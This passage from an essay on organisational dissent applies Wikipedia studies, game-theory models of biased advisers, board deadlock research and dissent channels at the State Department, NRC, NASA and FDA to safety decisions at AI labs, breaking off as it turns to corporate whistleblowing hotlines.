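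The polarisation scale is one unit long, running from a team in which everyone has the same politics to one divided equally between the two extremes. An increase across the whole scale multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles, and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science. The variation among all editors of political articles was only 0.04 units. An increase of that size would raise the odds by about 12% for political articles and by 2% or 3% for the others.

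The discussion pages, where editors argue about changes, suggest how this worked. Mixed teams argued more but were less abusive. They discussed fewer topics, in more varied language. They also appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research. One editor recalled that a dispute over the word "refugee" ended with arguments that would persuade an impartial observer.

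Balance seems to have been essential. Editors who tried alone to correct an article controlled by a like-minded group got into nastier disputes, which often ended in bans. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that editors chose which articles to work on, so people who willingly cooperate with political opponents may be better editors. They found no sign that the most polarised teams did worse, but couldn't show that a randomly assigned mixed team would do better.

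*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community (2023)* describes what can happen when one camp wins. From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia, introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and blocked editors who objected. The Serbian-language edition is similar in size and age and faced similar threats, but largely escaped this. The researchers count the political divisions among its editors as one of its strengths. Both editions started with the same software and founding principles, so the rules alone can't have protected the Serbian one. It probably helped that no single camp had enough control to decide how to apply them.

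### When lasting camps help

Several differences between Wikipedia's editors and the microcomputer executives probably explain much of the contrast. The editors argue on a public page, so it is hard to hide a fact or make a private deal. An editor can't cut an opponent's salary or block a promotion, although administrators can ban people. Opposing sides share a single article, so they have to keep negotiating over its text. Anyone can correct a mistake the next day.

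A lab can reproduce some of this. It can't publish arguments about how to break into a power grid, but it can keep a written record that every reviewer and the board can read. It can have someone outside a safety reviewer's chain of command set the reviewer's pay. It can agree in advance what evidence would stop a launch, as OpenAI did when it defined its Critical threshold. Reviewers who distrust each other's motives can then argue about whether a model meets the definition. James Evans, who worked on the Wikipedia study, told UChicago News that without such shared rules, conversations may become shorter and the work worse (*Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*).

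Balance is harder to reproduce. Safety staff who can only advise a chief executive are more like the lone editors facing an established group than one side of a mixed team. Giving both camps equal numbers on a committee won't help much if the chair always comes from the same camp. The safety camp needs some power that the other can't take away, such as the right to demand another week of tests or to put its case to the board. If each camp can block the other, they might get stuck, so somebody also has to be able to make the final decision.

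A lab can't hold the two sides of a dispute together as Wikipedia does. A Wikipedia editor who gives up loses all influence over the article, but an AI researcher who leaves a lab can still influence AI development by joining or founding a competitor. The losing side in a lab therefore has less reason to keep arguing, and the winning side may be glad to see it leave.

Camps are useful only while their members can still change their minds. A lab that collects written recommendations before each launch meeting can easily check this by having someone predict each reviewer's recommendation before the test results arrive, knowing only which team the reviewer is on. If the predictions are nearly always right, the results are no longer affecting the recommendations.

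## How much can a decision-maker learn from advisers who want something else?

If colleagues can predict a safety reviewer's recommendation before the tests have run, the executive has no reason to read it. Most reviewers are less predictable, because their recommendations depend both on their preference for more caution than the executive wants and on what they know about the model that the executive doesn't. Economists have used game theory to work out how much of an adviser's knowledge can reach the decision-maker in this situation, and whether disagreement has benefits that make up for the information lost. Their models show what follows from certain assumptions and aren't evidence about real companies, so their relevance depends on how well those assumptions fit a lab.

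### Warnings that the executive can't check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of this problem, in which someone with private information sends a message to a decision-maker whose choice affects them both. The lecture notes *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025) solve a simple case in which a manager advises shareholders on how much to invest. The same mathematics applies to a safety adviser and an executive.

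The adviser knows how hazardous a new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 where every value is equally likely. The executive chooses a level of caution on the same scale and wants it to equal the hazard. The adviser wants it to exceed the hazard by a fixed amount, b. Each person's loss is the square of the gap between the caution they wanted and the caution they got, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same size. The executive knows b but can't check the adviser's message, and the adviser faces no penalty for exaggerating. Economists call such messages "cheap talk".

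Suppose b is 0.05 and the executive takes the adviser's numbers at face value. An adviser who sees a hazard of 0.50 will report 0.55. Once the executive expects this and subtracts 0.05, the adviser adds 0.10 instead, and so on, until the executive can soon learn nothing from a precise number.

Vague messages can still convey honest information. Suppose the adviser can only say "low", "medium" or "high", and the executive responds with caution of 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An adviser who sees a hazard of 0.10 wants caution of 0.15. "Low" produces 0.08 too little caution and "medium" 0.15 too much, so the adviser honestly says "low". The adviser switches to "medium" at a hazard of about 0.13 and to "high" at about 0.47, where the two nearest responses are equally far from what the adviser wants. The executive's three responses are the midpoints of the resulting hazard ranges.

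For this to work, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b. Even if the lowest range is almost nothing, N ranges take up at least 4b × (1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), or 2N(N − 1)b. The scale has a length of 1, so the maximum number of messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. At b = 0.05, the maximum is three, because three messages need at least 0.6 of the scale and four would need at least 1.2.

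| Extra caution the adviser wants (b) | Distinct messages the executive can believe | Cut-offs between them | Reduction in the executive's average loss, compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | none | 0% |

The more caution the adviser wants compared with the executive, the less the executive can learn from the adviser's warnings. The executive can believe a warning only if exaggerating it would leave the adviser worse off, so the next stronger warning must lead to more caution than even the adviser wants. When the two disagree more, the steps between warnings have to be larger, and the adviser has fewer distinct levels of warning to choose from.

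The adviser's reports lose the most detail when the hazard is high. At b = 0.2, the adviser can credibly say that the hazard is below 0.1, but every hazard from 0.1 to 1 produces the same warning and the same response of 0.55. A cautious adviser is therefore most informative when saying that a model is safe. By the same reasoning, a product manager who wants less caution than the executive is most informative when warning of danger. Jiang describes a similar result in which investors can believe stock analysts' bad news but not their good news, because the analysts may want to promote a share.

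Vagueness hurts both sides. The adviser's average loss is always the executive's plus b², so the adviser would also do better if the executive could trust precise reports. The outcome can also be worse than the table suggests. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that, even when the two want almost the same thing, there is always an outcome in which the executive ignores every message and the adviser, knowing this, takes no care over what to say. Crawford and Sobel thought it more natural to expect the most informative outcome, but people who have spent years in opposing camps may well end up in the least informative one.

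Some of the model's assumptions fit a lab. An executive can't easily check a safety researcher's judgement, which is much of what the researcher knows, and everyone usually knows who tends to want more caution. But lying has consequences among colleagues who meet every few weeks, because a researcher who has raised several false alarms loses credibility. That should make real warnings more informative than the model predicts. Nobody has measured b in a lab, so the table shows how information declines, not how much any company loses. The model also assumes the executive's preferred level of caution is correct. If the executive is too willing to take risks with other people's safety, the public may be closer to the adviser's view, and the lost information does more harm than these figures suggest.

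### Ways around the limit

One solution is to let the adviser decide. The executive then always gets b more caution than they want, for a loss of b², but the decision uses everything the adviser knows. At b = 0.2 this loss is 0.040, compared with 0.061 when the adviser can only send one of two messages. At b = 0.25 the adviser can't tell the executive anything useful, yet handing over the decision is still better than ignoring the adviser (a loss of 0.063 against 0.083). Ignoring the adviser is better only when b is above about 0.29. This is a fairly strong argument for letting safety staff make some decisions themselves, but it assumes they already know the hazard.

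A second adviser can also help. If two advisers both know the hazard exactly, the executive can follow their reports when they match and otherwise do something both of them dislike, so neither gains by exaggerating alone. Wolitzky describes the simplest version of this scheme and notes that its assumptions aren't necessarily realistic. In a lab, two careful researchers can read the same evidence differently, so the executive would end up punishing honest differences.

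People may also believe a comparison when they wouldn't believe a rating. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take one, but doesn't care which. The seller therefore has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer benefits too. An executive might likewise learn little from a safety team that rates every hazard as serious, but quite a lot from how the team ranks them. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because a seller who even slightly prefers to sell one of the goods may recommend that one regardless of quality. A safety team might similarly put the hazards it specialises in first.

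The most useful remedy for a lab is evidence the executive can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of communication into those where people can say anything and those, which Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, where people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Test results belong mostly to the second group, because the executive can ask for the logs or have someone repeat the test.

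Withholding information is also difficult. Suppose a product manager wants as little caution as possible and has a test score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most dangerous. If managers never showed their scores, the executive would assume 0.5, so a manager with a score of 0.3 would show it. Once everyone with a score below 0.5 did the same, the executive would assume a silent manager's score is about 0.75, so a manager with 0.6 would show it too. This continues until only a manager with the worst score would hide it, and the executive can guess that score from the silence. Economists call this unravelling.

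Unravelling works only if the executive knows that the manager has a score. A lab can arrange this by listing the tests in advance and requiring a result for each. Unravelling also works less well when a result is ambiguous. If a model fails to write a working cyberattack, it may be unable to, or the testers may have given it poor tools. The logs show what the model did, but the executive still needs the adviser's judgement about what it could have done. With verifiable results, Crawford and Sobel's limit therefore still applies, but to less of what the adviser knows.

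### Disagreement as a reason to investigate

So far we have assumed that the adviser knows the hazard from the start. In a lab, somebody has to discover it through months of work, and people with different opinions may put in different amounts of effort.

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser and a decision-maker who want the same thing but start with different beliefs about the facts. In a lab, an adviser and an executive might both want caution to match the hazard, but the adviser expects the hazard to be higher. Each knows what the other believes. The adviser chooses how hard to search for evidence and finds the effort burdensome. Searching harder raises the chance of finding a result, which is informative but imperfect. The adviser can hide a result but can't fake one, and the executive can't tie the adviser's pay to effort or results.

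Disagreement makes this adviser work harder because the adviser thinks the executive is wrong and expects evidence to change the executive's mind. Suppose their initial estimates differ by one standard deviation of their uncertainty about the hazard, and a test result deserves as much weight as an initial estimate. If the adviser can't hide evidence, showing the executive a result is worth two and a half times as much to this adviser as to one who agreed with the executive from the start.

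The other reason is that the executive grows suspicious of an adviser who brings no evidence. An adviser who expects danger will tend to hide reassuring results, so when they report finding nothing, the executive suspects they are hiding one and becomes less cautious than before. Che and Kartik call this rational "prejudice". A safety researcher who repeatedly warns of danger without evidence may therefore make a release more likely, which gives them a strong incentive to run the test.

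An adviser who disagrees with the executive works harder to find evidence but also hides some of the results. If finding evidence took no effort, the executive would do best with a like-minded adviser. But when it does take effort and the available advisers are equally able, Che and Kartik prove that the executive should choose one who disagrees at least a little. An adviser who disagrees slightly hides very little, and the extra effort is large by comparison. The proof doesn't extend to wide disagreement, where the harm from hidden results may outweigh the benefit of the extra effort.

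Disagreement in this model makes people look for more information before the meeting starts, which is a second benefit beyond the one in the pilot experiment, where it made students share more of what they already knew.

Disagreement about facts gives an adviser more reason to investigate than disagreement about values does. An adviser who shares the executive's estimate of the hazard, but would want more caution at any level of hazard, doesn't expect the evidence to move the executive in either direction on average. That adviser has less reason to look for evidence, and still has a reason to hide results. The adviser who searches hardest is the one Che and Kartik call a zealot, who wants more caution and also believes that the evidence will support it. Someone who wants more caution but expects the tests to come back clean searches less. A lab that wants its safety staff to investigate should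 probably worry less about hiring people with alarming predictions than about hiring people who would oppose a release whatever the tests found.

Che and Kartik also weaken the case for letting the adviser decide. An adviser who makes the decision doesn't have to persuade anyone, and so has much less reason to look for evidence. Deimen and Szalay (2017) reach a similar conclusion by studying an expert who chooses what to learn about. An expert who makes the decision learns only what serves the expert's own aims, while one who has to convince somebody else may gather information that is equally useful to both. When this happens, asking for advice is better than handing over the decision.

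A wide gap between an adviser's goals and the executive's can also lead the adviser to gather less information in the first place. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, changed Crawford and Sobel's model so that the adviser has to spend resources to get information. He found that the adviser then passes on everything it learns, because it has no reason to gather detail that the executive won't believe. In a lab, this would mean candid reports based on too few tests, and an auditor who looked only for hidden results wouldn't find anything wrong.

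Che and Kartik's assumptions fit a lab better than Crawford and Sobel's. Staff disagree openly about how dangerous AI is, many of them share the goal of avoiding a disaster, and much of the evidence is hard to fake. But Che and Kartik's model leaves out who controls the resources needed to investigate. A safety researcher needs computing time and access to the strongest AI models, and an executive who doesn't want to hear the answer can refuse both.

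### Two advocates or one examiner

A lab could instead ask one neutral person to look for evidence on both sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why this can be harder than it sounds. Suppose a lab plans a limited release. Evidence of danger alone would make it delay, evidence of safety alone would make it release the model widely, and both kinds of evidence together would leave the plan unchanged. Searching for either kind takes a month and succeeds 40% of the time. The lab can't observe how hard anyone searches, so it can reward people only according to the decision that follows.

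An examiner who gets a bonus whenever the plan changes has a 40% chance of earning it after searching one side for evidence. Searching the other side too raises the chance only to 48%, because evidence found on both sides cancels out. The bonus has to equal 12.5 months of work to justify the second month of searching, and the examiner then earns, on average, the equivalent of six months' work for doing two. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus is large enough, because the second search doesn't make a change of plan more likely.

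Two advocates avoid this problem. One earns a bonus if the lab delays, the other if it releases widely. When both search, each has a 24% chance of winning, so a bonus worth just over four months' work is enough to cover, on average, the one month each spends. The lab gets both investigations for a third of the cost. *Partisan Advocates* extends this research to contracts that also reward the information itself, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

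A safety researcher who cares about preventing harm and a product manager who hopes for promotion have incentives similar to those of the two advocates, even though labs don't pay researchers for each delay. The rest of the model fits labs less well. It assumes that both advocates have the same chance of finding evidence, but one side of a lab may have far more staff and computing time. It also assumes a judge who weighs the evidence impartially, and a chief executive who has already promised investors a launch is closer to a third advocate.

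### Staff who drag their feet

People who have no say in a decision may still influence it if the executive needs them to carry it out. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a decision-maker who knows more about which project will succeed and an implementer who does the work. Each has a personal preference between the projects. In a 2005 draft, Landier and colleagues called the implementer's influence "passive resistance".

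Suppose an executive has to choose between releasing a model now and rebuilding its safeguards first. Only one of these can succeed, and the executive values a successful release 1.3 times as much as a successful rebuild. If the engineers will work equally hard on either, the executive chooses the release whenever its chance of being the right choice is above 43%. But if the engineers prefer the rebuild, they may put less effort into a release, so that even a well-chosen release succeeds only 80% of the time. The threshold then rises to 49%, close to the 50% that someone with no preference would use. The engineers' reluctance means the executive has to pay more attention to the evidence, even if nobody objects.

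The executive's orders also become more credible. Engineers who know that the executive needs good evidence before overriding their preference can infer from an order to release that the evidence is probably good, which restores some of their motivation. They still put less effort into projects they dislike, even when those projects are the right choice. Landier and colleagues therefore find that some divergence in preferences can be useful, despite the lost effort.

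This model fits labs in one important way, because they depend on scarce engineers with strong opinions. But the executive in the model fears only that the project will fail. A release can succeed commercially and still harm people, and in that case the engineers' reluctance restrains the executive only if it also threatens the commercial result. If the release goes ahead anyway, half-hearted work could make it more dangerous. Engineers who are impatient to release can also put less effort into safeguards. And if an executive can get AI agents to do the work instead, the engineers' resistance has much less effect.

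### Blocking a change that everyone prefers

All these models have one person in charge, but a board of directors decides by vote and can deadlock. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) cites a survey in which 67% of directors reported that their board had been unable to decide some issues. The paper shows that a board can keep a policy even when every director prefers the available alternative.

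In the model, a board votes by majority at two meetings. At each meeting it can keep the current policy or adopt one new alternative. All directors value a policy's quality, which ranges from 0 to 1, but each also gets an extra benefit, B, from policies of a favourite type. No type is the favourite of a majority. At the second meeting, the directors without a favourite at stake decide the vote, so the better policy wins. The problem arises at the first meeting, because directors vote with the second in mind.

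Suppose three directors are choosing how to oversee a lab's riskiest experiments. One favours outside auditors, one an internal team and one automated monitoring. The current policy has a quality of 0.2, and the only alternative on offer, nobody's favourite, has a quality of 0.6. Each director knows that their favourite may come up at the next meeting against whatever policy is in place. It would have an 80% chance of beating the current policy but only a 40% chance of beating the alternative. Each director may therefore vote to keep the current policy, even though it is worse, because it will be easier to replace.

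Donaldson and colleagues show that this deadlock happens when

p × B ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2,

where p is the chance that a particular director's favourite comes up next time, δ is the weight that directors give to the future compared with the present, and v₀ and v₁ are the qualities of the current policy and the alternative. In the example, if p is 0.3 and the future counts twice as much as the present, B has to be at least 3. That is a very strong preference. A director who feels this way would take the worst possible policy of the favourite type over the best possible policy of any other. Ordinary differences of opinion won't usually be enough, especially on a large board, because p can't be higher than one divided by the number of directors.

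The same reasoning can make a board replace a good policy with a worse one, for instance by appointing a weak interim chief executive. Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards* gives the example of Uber, whose divided board left it without a chief executive for months in 2017, although everyone seemed to agree that any candidate would be better than none. Donaldson and colleagues quote press reports that some people thought Travis Kalanick, a director and former chief executive, would prefer a weak successor who would make his return easier.

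This model suits a lab's board, such as OpenAI's in 2023, better than it suits OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose chair can settle a dispute alone. A board's options change constantly, as the model assumes, and directors with sincerely opposed views about AI can deadlock as self-interested ones can. Directors who expect to leave soon have less reason to vote strategically, so short terms help. Giving current directors some influence over who joins the board can also help, because a director who expects to gain allies doesn't need to keep a weak policy in place.

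A board on which most directors share a preference doesn't deadlock, but it adopts the policies it favours even when they are worse. Donaldson and colleagues find that shareholders do better with a diverse board when directors' preferences are mild, and with a like-minded board when they are very strong. The comparison counts only the value to shareholders, so it doesn't show whether a lab's board united behind faster releases would be safer than a deadlocked one.

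## Do official dissent channels change decisions?

Unlike directors on a deadlocked board, most employees who object to a decision have no vote, so several American government agencies run dissent channels for them. Objections made this way have seldom reversed a decision. More often they have changed its conditions or allowed time for more tests, and they seem to work best when somebody with independent authority takes them up.

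*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) distinguishes reporting channels from resolution channels. Leaders learn about a disagreement through a reporting channel but have little obligation to act on it. A resolution channel is a longer procedure for settling the disagreement, and agencies tend to use it for technical disputes. The State Department's channel is close to a reporting channel, while the nuclear regulator's is a resolution channel.

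### Diplomats who wrote to the Secretary of State

In 1970 about 50 American diplomats signed a letter protesting the invasion of Cambodia, and President Nixon reportedly wanted them fired. The State Department set up its Dissent Channel the following year, partly so that diplomats could raise objections to the Vietnam War with the Secretary of State while keeping them out of the newspapers.

Any American employee of the State Department can send a message through its Dissent Channel. The Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's in-house advisers, pass it to the Secretary and a few other senior officials, and are supposed to send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals, but they don't require anyone to delay the policy while a reply is pending, and no panel decides who is right. According to press reports, employees usually send four or five messages a year.

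One of the first messages in the State Department's Dissent Channel came in April 1971 from the consulate in Dhaka, where 20 American officials protested the US government's silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon continued to support Pakistan, and the department recalled the consul general, Archer Blood, who had endorsed the message.

The best-known recent messages were not much more effective. In June 2016, 51 diplomats called for air strikes on the Syrian government to force it to negotiate. Secretary of State John Kerry met some of them, but President Obama didn't order the strikes. In January 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". The administration later revised the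 ban, but only after courts had blocked it.

The Kabul message is the most instructive because its warning was correct. On July 13, 2021, 23 embassy employees warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August, and urged the State Department to speed up the evacuation. Kabul fell on August 15, earlier than they had feared. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told Congress that he had read and answered the message, and that the department was already doing much of what it proposed. The US government did announce evacuation flights for Afghan interpreters on July 14, but that was too soon for the message to have been the cause. The channel worked as designed and brought a correct warning to the department's leadership within days, but it is hard to identify anything that changed as a result.

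This record may look worse than it is, because the public knows mainly about the messages that leaked. A thousand signatures give a message more weight than one does, but a message that so many people have seen won't stay private, and a president may find it harder to give way in public.

The channel still exists, at least on paper. A section of the State Department's personnel manual dated January 2, 2026 exempts dissent channel messages from the review the department requires for other employee statements (State Department, 2026). The diplomats' professional association gave its awards for constructive dissent in 2025 (The Foreign Service Journal, *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent*, 2026). In March 2025, Reuters reported that more than 700 employees had signed a letter, meant for the channel, against dismantling the foreign aid agency USAID. The administration closed the agency's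 operations that July.

### A panel for nuclear engineers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. Employees who disagree with a draft document can refuse to concur when it comes up for approval. If the agency has already taken a position, they can object by filing a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO).

The DPO procedure is much stronger than the State Department's. A DPO normally goes to a panel of three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. The objector can stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case, and can appeal the result. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, says that appeals go to the agency's Executive Director for Operations and that whoever decides a case has to give reasons.

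Few NRC staff use the DPO process. They had filed 28 DPOs since 2004, NRC (2014) reported, and the agency had issued 24 decisions. The NRC had nearly 4,000 employees, so that is about one case a year for every 1,400 people. There seems to be no public count of how many decisions changed anything. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one DPO that changed nothing. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could survive earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. A panel disagreed in 2014, and Peck lost his appeal.

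Harrison interviewed senior managers, objectors and outsiders, who broadly agreed that the NRC would keep these procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal answer. They also agreed that little can be learned from the number of cases, since it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, so colleagues may settle many disagreements before anyone files a form.

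The review gathered more than 400 complaints about the two procedures. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who decided the cases mostly complained about how long the process took. Harrison called this the biggest challenge of the project. His proposals included letting managers dismiss a repeated objection without a panel and letting them appoint fewer than three reviewers. These changes would save time, but people who already think they can't win may expect them only to get objections rejected sooner.

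The non-concurrence rules allowed an official with a "compelling reason" to sign the disputed document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection. This exception matters more for an AI lab, because a lab with a launch date nearly always has a compelling reason. A similar exception could leave its reviewers answering objections to models that customers are already using.

### How afraid are the NRC's staff?

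The NRC was encouraged that only 15% of employees in an agency-wide survey would be unwilling to file a DPO. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* gives less encouraging survey figures from 2015, when 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Only 64% thought the agency's climate let people take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. One in five had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view.

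The most alarming figure on retaliation is the least reliable, because two or three DPO cases a year are too few for a survey of filers to show how often retaliation happens. Utility Dive reported that every filer who answered a 2016 survey felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation, pointed out that "every" could mean one person.

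A few cases can still spread fear, though. If 28 people file objections in a decade and the agency sidelines three of them, most of the staff may have heard about one of those three and none of the other 25. Harrison similarly warned that one bad experience can deter both the objector and any colleagues who hear of it. For this reason he thought an ombudsman, who would coach both sides and try to settle disputes informally, would do more good than any other change. In 2019 the NRC was also considering new ways for staff to report retaliation. The law may not help them much. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints has called it "untested" whether the statutory protections cover dissent channels.

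### Two objections that never reached the top

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints would be too stiff to work in the cold. NASA managers attacked the evidence as inconclusive. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Thiokol's managers then approved the launch. A joint failed, and all seven astronauts died. The senior NASA officials who gave the final go-ahead had not heard about the engineers' advice.

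In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers tried several times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but mission managers turned them down. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. The damaged wing failed on re-entry, killing the crew of seven. The accident board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Michael Roberto, a management professor who studied the accident, recalls in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026) that leaders had played down an ambiguous threat and that experts found it hard to bring them bad news.

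The Challenger engineers objected, but their own managers gave in before the objection could go any further. Before Columbia's return, an engineer wrote the strongest objection but never sent it. A formal channel deals fairly well with the first problem because it lets people take an objection past those who want to drop it, but it does little to get someone to send an objection they are holding back.

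After the Columbia disaster, NASA gave its engineering, safety and medical specialists a chain of command separate from the managers whose projects they check. NASA calls the people in this chain technical authorities. Team members can also register a formal dissent, which goes to the next level of management for a decision and can continue up to the head of the agency.

The new arrangement faced a serious test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and overruled them. They accepted this, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, which doesn't prove Griffin was right. But unlike in 1986, the person who decided to launch knew about the objection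 and had to answer it.

### Bringing Starliner home

Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built for NASA, took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024 on a test flight planned to last about a week. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a while the capsule couldn't move towards the station. Four of them started working again, and the capsule docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should return in Starliner or wait months for a SpaceX capsule.

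Leaders of NASA's commercial crew programme, which managed the Boeing contract, leaned towards using Starliner. The technical authorities and others felt these leaders ignored or undervalued their input. In the report extracts that Roberto quotes, NASA's investigators say it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision.

NASA made that decision on August 24 at an agency-level review, where officials present and reconcile formal dissents, as the agency had explained beforehand (NASA, 2024). There was little dissent left to reconcile, because every NASA organisation polled, including the crew programme and all three technical authorities, chose to bring Starliner back empty, according to SpacePolicyOnline. Ken Bowersox, who chaired the review, told SpaceNews that the choice had been very close and had become clear to him only in the final week.

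Those with doubts got more time, the tests didn't settle the questions about the thrusters, and the others came to agree with the doubters without a recorded vote against anyone. As in the pilot experiment, disagreement helped mainly by prolonging the discussion. The outcome also depended on the astronauts having somewhere safe to wait.

Starliner landed safely in September, but a thruster in the crew module failed during the descent, leaving a single backup. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that losing the backup "would have resulted in a loss of crew". This supports the decision to keep the astronauts off, although much of the argument had been about the service module's thrusters.

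### What those meetings were like

In 2024 officials played down the conflict. Steve Stich, who managed the crew programme, told reporters that he "would not characterize it as heated", according to The Space Review. But NASA's investigation report, released in February 2026, drew on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers, and some of them described a much more heated conflict. One described yelling in meetings, and another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". One official told the investigators that there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams", as quoted by The Independent.

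Some of the causes were mundane. The mission management meetings had no published agenda, so people came to every one in case it decided the astronauts' return. Technical teams said they had too little time to study the data between meetings. Some felt they had to prove the capsule was unsafe, the same burden of proof the Columbia board had criticised two decades earlier. Others stopped trying, and one interviewee recalled people saying "Why bother?" about a leader who seemed to have made up his mind.

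The formal right to dissent didn't prevent any of this. People could have used it at the final review, but by then what the investigators called "organizational silence" had already set in, and no one can know what the silent people would have added. The meetings improved after Boeing replaced some key people and senior leaders recognised that they should have intervened earlier.

The same safeguards failed to stop the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk without resolving the cause. NASA now admits that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influenced its engineering decisions, especially during and after the mission. Deadlines probably contributed too, since the programme spent 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a planned launch date. People at a lab that releases a new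 model every few months are always working that close to a launch, and they usually lack a backup like the second capsule NASA had in August 2024.

### Drug reviewers who lost the argument

All these cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more complete record, because when it approves a new drug it must publish the scientific reviews, including those by staff who disagreed. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines the files for all 174 novel drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015.

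Forty-two of the files (24%) contained at least one disagreement, and some contained more than one kind. In 12 files, reviewers or leaders disagreed about whether to approve the drug. In 10, they disagreed about which patients should get it, and in 35, about the terms of approval, such as safety warnings and follow-up studies. Most of the disagreements were between disciplines or with the leadership, and 12% were between reviewers in the same discipline.

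The study includes only approved drugs, so everyone who opposed approval in these 12 cases necessarily lost. It shows who they were, but it can't show how often objectors prevail, because it omits any drug that a reviewer's objection kept off the market.

| Role | Disputes over approval involving this role | Disputes in which this role opposed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reviewers | 6 | 5 |
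| Statisticians | 4 | 3 |
| Cross-disciplinary team leaders | 8 | 4 |
| Division directors | 9 | 1 |
| Office directors | 5 | 0 |

The people who examined the data most closely usually opposed approval, while their superiors usually favoured it. This pattern could result from the selection of cases rather than from superiors being less cautious. A director who opposes a drug can usually refuse it, so cases in which the director was the more cautious one would mostly be missing.

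Reviewers who lost the main argument may still have achieved something. Eleven of the 12 drugs came with a required follow-up study or a plan for managing their risks. MacGregor and colleagues don't say how common such conditions were among undisputed drugs, so this alone proves little. Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues provide better evidence in a 2023 follow-up, *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*. They checked whether each drug later received a new or stronger warning, was the subject of an FDA safety notice or was withdrawn for safety reasons. At least one of these happened to 38% of the disputed drugs and 62% of the others. The disputed drugs were also more likely to have started out with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a label (48% against 31%).

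Eadie and colleagues suggest that the disagreements led the FDA to act early, so it had less to fix afterwards. This is plausible, and it would have benefited patients who took the drugs in the first few years. But there are other explanations. Doctors may prescribe a drug with a boxed warning less often, leaving fewer side effects to discover. Some reviewers may have objected because a drug barely worked, which wouldn't lead to a safety warning later. The difference in boxed warnings is also only just statistically significant.

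The result still suggests that when a launch is going ahead anyway, a safety reviewer at a lab could ask for measures such as a smaller group of users, closer monitoring or a date for reviewing the decision. It helps if the objection stays visible. Harrison found that an FDA manager who goes against a recommendation has to write a memo explaining why, and that making differing opinions more visible had improved the agency's staff survey results. MacGregor and colleagues worried that differing opinions would become less visible because the FDA had begun to publish a single integrated review instead of separate ones.

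### Reports and lawsuits at a thousand companies

Companies have much more data on internal complaints than government agencies do, but the complaints are of a different kind. American law requires listed companies to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously, and most of their hotlines also take reports of harassment, theft and unsafe working conditions. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained nearly two million reports from about 1,000 companies that used the same hotline supplier. They summarised a draft of their study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) and published the study in 2020.

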